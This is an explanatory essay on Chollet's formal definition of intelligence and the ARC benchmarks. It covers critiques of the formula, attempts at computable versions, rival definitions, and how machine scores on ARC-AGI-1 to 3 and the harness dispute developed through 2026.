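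In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) adds that the ratios depend on the programming language. Chollet correctly notes that switching languages changes H by at most a constant, but the constant can be very large. Gurevich imagines a difficulty of 1/100, from 1 bit divided by 100 bits. In a language where every program needs an extra million bits, this becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. That language is perverse, and Gurevich accepts that an evaluator could fix a sensible one in advance. But for solutions of a few hundred bits, even sensible languages could give very different ratios. He also points out that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and he thinks the approach doesn't really need it.

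Priors can also lower the score twice, by raising the denominator and lowering the numerator. If learner A starts with 200 more relevant bits that it would have picked up in training anyway, priors rise to 0.3, experience falls to 0.3, and the score stays at 0.67. But if the extra bits come from the 400 that training didn't supply, priors rise to 0.3, difficulty falls to 0.2, and the score drops to 0.25. If only the denominator had changed, the score would have been 0.5. Chollet needs the numerator to fall too, because otherwise a system that started with the solution would still get a positive score. Yet he also calls innate assumptions the source of people's ability to generalize, and he says that assumptions about how to learn should not count against a system because they *are* intelligence. The formula has no way to exempt them, and he concedes in a footnote that the line between them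 and ordinary knowledge is subjective.

The formula also leaves out how much computation a learner uses. A learner that tries every possible program for a thousand years scores the same as one that finds the answer in a second, if they use the same information. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but in 2019 he thought efficiency with information was the most useful focus for research. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes his definition as assuming unlimited data, computing power and time. This description is right about computing power and time but wrong about data, since experience is in the denominator.

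In Chollet's formula, the evaluator chooses the tasks, their values and the thresholds. Suppose one system scores 0.6 on verbal tasks and 0.2 on spatial ones, and another scores the reverse. They tie if the two kinds of task have equal value. Otherwise, the system that does better on the more highly valued kind ranks higher. This dependence on the evaluator's choices follows from Chollet's view that intelligence only makes sense relative to a scope, but it means two evaluators can apply the formula correctly and rank the same systems differently.

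Chollet's general reply is that he intends his definition to guide research, not to be the "one true" definition, and he suggests that developers could optimize a computable approximation of it. For actual comparisons, he recommends the much simpler method of choosing systems with similar priors, giving them the same tasks and threshold, and seeing which needs the least experience. This is sensible, and it makes most of the formula unnecessary.

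### Attempts at a computable version

In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) built an index that a computer can calculate. A model reads an instruction in English, such as searching Google and saving the results to a file, and writes a program made of connected blocks. The index compares this program with a reference solution. A task's difficulty is the distance from its reference solution to the nearest program in the training set. Using more training examples or more computing lowers the score.

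Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tested four small language models. The smallest, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, had the highest index, 7,903. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 6,421. It performed about equally well after the same number of examples but used 70 times as much computing. The gap in scores is narrow because the index uses the logarithm of computing, and the researchers chose its constants from trends in their own experiments. The test tasks were also very close to the training tasks, at an average distance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment measured little generalization.

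Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measured only the numerator. They estimate what fraction of the hypotheses that fit the training data also do well on the test. If one in 1,024 does, a learner needs 10 bits of guidance beyond the data to pick it out. This avoids the planet problem, because a preference for simple rules counts as part of the guidance. By their estimates, recognizing everyday objects takes more guidance than reading handwritten digits, and learning new categories of simple images from a few examples can take more than classifying complex photographs. The results depend on which hypotheses one allows, much as Chollet's depend on the programming language. Boopathy and colleagues aimed to capture trends more than exact values.

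Another approach is to build tasks whose difficulty is known. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026), each world combines a set of rules, and difficulty depends on which rules the learner never saw in training. This gives exact control over difficulty, but the hardest level is only "a small step" towards what Chollet calls broad generalization.

The C-Test, an older test by José Hernández-Orallo, also had a computable measure. It graded sequence puzzles by a version of complexity that takes running time into account. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) said its formal definition of intelligence was the only one known to have produced a usable test. Chollet mentions the C-Test as a forerunner.

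### Is pretraining prior knowledge or experience?

A language model learns from vast amounts of text before it starts a particular task. Whether this pretraining counts as priors or as experience depends on when we say the task begins, and that choice can greatly change the model's intelligence score.

Suppose the well-prepared system in the table is a language model. Pretraining supplied 700 of the 1,000 bits, and the examples in the prompt supplied 200. If the task begins when the model receives the puzzle, pretraining counts as priors and the score is 0.11. If the task begins before pretraining, the 700 bits move from priors to experience and the denominator stays at 0.9. Difficulty can rise, however, because the initial system is now an untrained network. If the simplest program that fits the prompt's examples contains none of those 700 bits, difficulty becomes 0.8 and the score becomes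 0.89, so the same model could score eight times as high with the same answers.

Chollet's set-up favours the first reading, because he uses "experience" to mean data from the task itself. Other researchers differ. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) treats the training text as experience, because a language model begins with no prior knowledge of language and infers everything from its corpus, whereas evolution gives a child a head start. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) classes pretraining as a form of learning, but notes that it also changes which solutions a network tends to learn later, as a prior does.

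Counting pretraining as priors is consistent, but nobody can measure how large those priors are. Only relevant information counts, so the evaluator can't judge by the size of the training set. They would have to work out how much of the information stored in billions of parameters would shorten the solution to this one puzzle. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues ran into a simpler form of the problem. They gave the priors of their pretrained models a small constant value, so pretraining hardly affected the scores, and they admitted they did not know how to compare such models fairly with ones trained from scratch.

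The same difficulty applies to people. Under the rule that a task begins when the learner meets it, a thirty-year-old's priors include three decades of seeing, reading and solving problems. Chollet wants to count only what people are born with, which he thinks is limited because evolution can encode information in genes only slowly, and only about stable features of the world. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues wonder whether human priors should instead have infinite weight, given how long evolution took. Nobody can quantify the priors of a person or a language model, so the formula can't be used to determine which learns more efficiently. Chollet's simpler method can't settle this either, because it requires systems with similar priors.

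One way forward is to control a model's training data. *Learning to Learn a Language* pretrains a model on artificial sequences, each from a freshly generated "language", and uses no human text. The model can then pick up patterns in real language from its prompt, and when given numerals, it learns to count, compare quantities and add approximately. Its priors are still hard to measure in bits, but researchers know they don't come from English text or arithmetic textbooks.

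### Rival definitions

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, through perception and thought in people and through computation in machines. They object that Chollet's definition centres on learning, which is only one of many mental abilities. Someone who sees at once how to solve a strange puzzle is acting intelligently, even if they learn hardly anything. Chollet could say that this person has gained skill from very little experience, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of learning. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant had a similar doubt and wanted to know which real-world phenomenon it was meant to describe.

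Gignac and Szodorai agree with Chollet that skill at a practised task is different from intelligence. In one study, two college students practised remembering digits for about 250 hours and increased the number they could recall from a typical seven or so to 68 and 82. Other research found that training memory for digits did not improve memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai's definition is easier to apply than Chollet's because an examiner only has to find tasks the test-taker hasn't practised. But some tasks are more novel than others, and Gignac and Szodorai offer no scale for novelty, which Chollet's generalization difficulty was meant to provide.

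*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) rejects the link between intelligence and learning. Under its definition, a language model with frozen parameters and no way to learn is intelligent in a domain if it reliably produces correct answers there. On that view, Chollet measures a separate quality, the speed of improvement. But this definition doesn't distinguish models that can adapt when the problems change from models that can't.

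In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes limits on time and computing part of the definition. Gignac and Szodorai reply that adaptation is too broad, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning. The tanning example fails because the version of Wang's definition they quote covers only information-processing systems. Their example of birds that migrate partly by instinct is better.

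Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also starts from adaptation. He argues that Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, is subjective because it scores software apart from the hardware that runs it and the world that determines whether it succeeds. A program that succeeds can fail if the hardware or the world changes. Bennett would compare whole systems, counting A as more adaptable than B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. This removes the need for task values and a reference language, but it gives no ranking when each system can do something the other can't, as is usually true of people and machines.

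## The ARC tests and what machine scores on them show

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus so that developers could not raise a system's score with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Machines made little progress on it for years. Since late 2024 they have caught up on one version after another, and people now argue mostly about what the scores mean.

### The original puzzles

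Each puzzle in the 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1, begins with about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new input grid, choosing the height and width of the output and the colour of every cell. In one of Chollet's examples, the inputs contain several small shapes and the output is the shape that appears most often, so a grid with four crosses and two squares would become a single cross. A nearly correct grid gets no credit, though Chollet allowed three tries.

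The set has 400 training puzzles, 400 public test puzzles and 200 private ones. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the private ones are meant to test developer-aware generalization.

The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They assume only Core Knowledge, which, according to a theory in developmental psychology, humans are born with or acquire very early. For ARC, this means knowing that objects hold together, persist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact. It also includes the idea of pursuing a goal, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry and being inside or outside a shape. Chollet wanted people and machines to start from the same assumptions, but he could control only what knowledge the puzzles require, and a language model has far more than that.

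Chollet acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and that he had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle requires. He also acknowledged that the thousand puzzles might overlap enough to allow unintelligent shortcuts. He thought an interactive test would be better, with a score based on how much feedback the test-taker needs before it reliably gets the right answer.

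### How well people do

Chollet's 2019 evidence of human performance came from three people with high IQs. At least one of them solved each puzzle. A later study estimated human accuracy at 83.8%, but it covered only 40 of the training puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on all 400 training puzzles and all 400 public test puzzles, and they averaged about 64% on the test puzzles.

"Humans can solve ARC" can mean that almost every puzzle is solvable by somebody, or that a typical person can solve about two-thirds of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and now runs the tests, usually emphasizes the first meaning. For example, its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that people with no prior training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. Confirming that somebody can solve each task is a good way to check that the tasks are fair, but a poor benchmark for whether a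 machine has reached an ordinary person's level.

### From 0% to 91%

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique appeared able to approach ARC, and for several years none did. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% with a program that searched for other programs to solve the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score reached only about 34%. Models without special help scored from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o.

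Machine scores jumped in December 2024, when o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a surprising leap and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which the 2019 paper allows.

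ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but had puzzles that were harder for machines. The best competition entry that year scored 24.03%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. ARC Prize (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle, and software from the company Poetiq at 54% for $30 a puzzle. Poetiq's software had a language model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors.

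That lead over the competition entries did not last. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had scored 91.25% on the private puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Competition entries run offline, so they can't query commercial models, and they have a small computing budget. That budget doesn't cover training done beforehand, so the result shows that a system can solve these puzzles with little computing once it has been built, but not that it needed little computing to learn.

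### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and must work them out by trying things. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the Foundation's own tests and 55 private ones for competitions.

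This is close to Chollet's 2019 proposal to test machines on unfamiliar games and score them by how much experience they needed. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the median for people playing for the first time. Matching that baseline on every level of every game gives 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps a quarter of the credit, and one that takes three times as many keeps about 11%. Later levels count for more.

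A score of 100% is much better than the average person's, because about half of all players are slower than the median on any given level and the penalty for being slower is steep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

Frontier models began at about 0.5%, and most of the improvement came within two months, between July and September.

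| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, the September model, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The best offline competition entry reached 72.56% in December. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

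### The harness dispute

The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

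The Foundation had already examined 160 runs by two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, that scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation blamed flaws in the models' reasoning. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the test itself caused some of the models' confusion.

The Foundation used a plain harness because it makes weaknesses visible and treats every company's model alike. That is a reasonable way to compare models with each other, but OpenAI has the better case when models are compared with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The settings were also ordinary features of OpenAI's products, not designed specially for these games.

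*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness built for the test. The model has to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness raised the score on the public games to about 99% without changing the models' weights. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so some of the credit for generalizing belongs to them. They also used the second model to replay every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

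GPT-6 Astra then did something similar without being given the method. The Foundation found that the model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. If the model can devise the strategy itself, it is no longer valid to object that humans supplied it.

### Which kind of efficiency?

Chollet's 2019 definition is about efficiency with information, whereas the ARC tests report costs and action counts.

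ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls this relationship a key measure of efficiency. Cost reveals brute force, because a system that tries a billion candidate answers is expensive to run. But it also depends on chip prices and on what companies charge. If prices halve, the same model looks twice as efficient, even though the way it learns hasn't changed.

Action counts are much closer to the definition. Each action produces a new observation, so the count roughly measures a player's experience of the game. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses this one number to stand for data, time, computing and risk together. That doesn't work for computing, because a model can think for an hour between two moves without raising its count. Nor can the action count alone show whether extra thinking raises or lowers the total cost. In Astra's case it lowered the cost.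 With the standard harness, medium effort cost about $48,000 and scored 38.6%, while maximum effort cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7%. Maximum effort cost less because Astra made fewer moves, which required fewer calls to the model.

Neither measure accounts for priors. The action count compares how quickly Astra and a human tester learn a new game given what each already knows, but it doesn't measure which of them made better use of their earlier knowledge and experience.

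The form of the input matters too. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness gives models each frame as text, while people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning. If so, part of the early gap between human and model scores came from models having to interpret the frames as text.

### Practice puzzles and small models

Chollet said a good test should be impossible to practise for, and he thought ARC puzzles would be hard to generate artificially. Developers now generate them in large numbers. The generated puzzles don't reveal the private answers, but they let a system practise with similar rules, so it has less to work out during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* warned of "knowledge-dependent overfitting", where a model has learned so much about a type of task that it does well on hidden examples without much new reasoning.

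A better way to study efficiency is to leave out both pretraining and artificial practice. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned only from the ARC puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not the test answers. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test set, more than many large language models.

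This may be the most relevant machine result for Chollet's definition, because we know nearly everything the system learned from. But the test puzzles were public, so Vakde could use them to improve the design, and he says every concept needed to solve them also appears in the training set. The same approach scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, however, a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, so small models are improving quickly.

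Another cheap system is closer to Chollet's suggestion of a program that has Core Knowledge built in and searches for short programs. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network, and it solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Case and Danger wrote in much of the knowledge that Vakde's model had to learn, so the low price doesn't make their system a more efficient learner than that model.

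### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can also produce the correct grid with a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest object, and in every example the largest object also has the highest colour number. A model that reads the colours as numbers could get the right answer without using size.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's group looked for such shortcuts in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They gave puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set organized around Core Knowledge concepts, to three reasoning models and a group of people, and compared the rules each test-taker stated with the intended ones. When the models received the grids as text, they often got the right answer with a superficial rule, and did so more often than people. With images, their accuracy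 fell sharply, but they often stated the right rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images.

The researchers acknowledge that deciding whether a stated rule matches the intended concept takes some judgment. The rule a model states may also differ from the one it used, and the models are more than a year old. ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to pass with shortcuts, because a player who has misunderstood the rules wastes actions when a later level combines them in a new way. Astra's compact descriptions of game mechanics suggest that it had worked out many of them correctly.

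### What Chollet predicted

In 2019, Chollet predicted that if a program could solve ARC at a human level, people could teach it a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally need human-like fluid intelligence. Its scope would be close to that of the human mind. He based this partly on the fact that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's failed hopes for chess.

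The small systems are evidence against the prediction. Vakde's model beat many language models at ARC-AGI-1, but it was trained only on coloured grids and can't write a sentence. Its score of 44% is below the human average, so it does not directly refute Chollet, but it shows that a machine can gain a lot of skill at these puzzles without gaining much else. Chen's 91.25% is a fairer test, and it would support Chollet only if the winning system could also learn unrelated tasks from a few examples. Poetiq's earlier success raised similar doubts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company conceded its ARC solver was specialized, while saying the system behind it was meant for general use.

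Large models have both high scores and broad ability, but they had much of that ability before they scored well. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, it scored only 38.3% on the public games. Anyone judging it by ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated it.

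When narrow systems score high on ARC or broader systems score low, it is a sign that the test has weak validity, a problem Chollet admitted at the start. This makes it hard to accept the claim in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* that ARC is the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence.

### A remaining gap or a moving target?

The Foundation now defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. On this view, no single test can establish that a system is AGI. Each version of ARC measures a remaining gap between people and machines, and the Foundation designs a new version when machines close that gap. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the Foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop has planned yearly releases up to version 5.

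Critics say the test changes whenever a machine does well on it. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would matter little once models had better memory. Two months later, that looked like a good guess.

The Foundation's position is consistent, since passing a test of some human abilities does not prove that a machine has all of them. But its rule for choosing tasks is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so a new version will always begin with a low score. That first score shows that a gap exists somewhere, but not how large or important it is. The time models take to close the gap is more informative. The first version took about five years, from 2019 until o3. The third took less than six months before a model matched the human baseline almost perfectly.

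Chollet's statements have also shifted. In 2019 he expected a human-level ARC solver to have roughly the scope of human thought. By January 2025, after o3, he described ARC-AGI-1 as a very basic test that shows some fluid intelligence but gives little information about how close a system is to a person. In 2026 he told Fast Company Middle East that models failed at ARC-AGI-3 because they relied on "memorization and retrieval", whereas "a human is never lost". He also said that rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

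The improvement came within months, so it counts as real progress by Chollet's standard. It also makes memorization a much less convincing explanation. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games once the format was public, but the semi-private games were still new, and Astra learned most of their levels in fewer moves than the median person. Astra has not met the Foundation's definition of AGI, because short games on a coloured grid are a small part of what people can learn.

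The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The Foundation thinks recent AI proofs in mathematics show that models can work exhaustively through problems that someone has already formalized, which it considers short of invention. This distinction is harder to test than the earlier ones, because most people can learn a simple game in a few minutes but few ever produce a new idea in mathematics. The Foundation will need invention tasks that ordinary people can do if it wants to keep its rule that tasks must be easy for humans.
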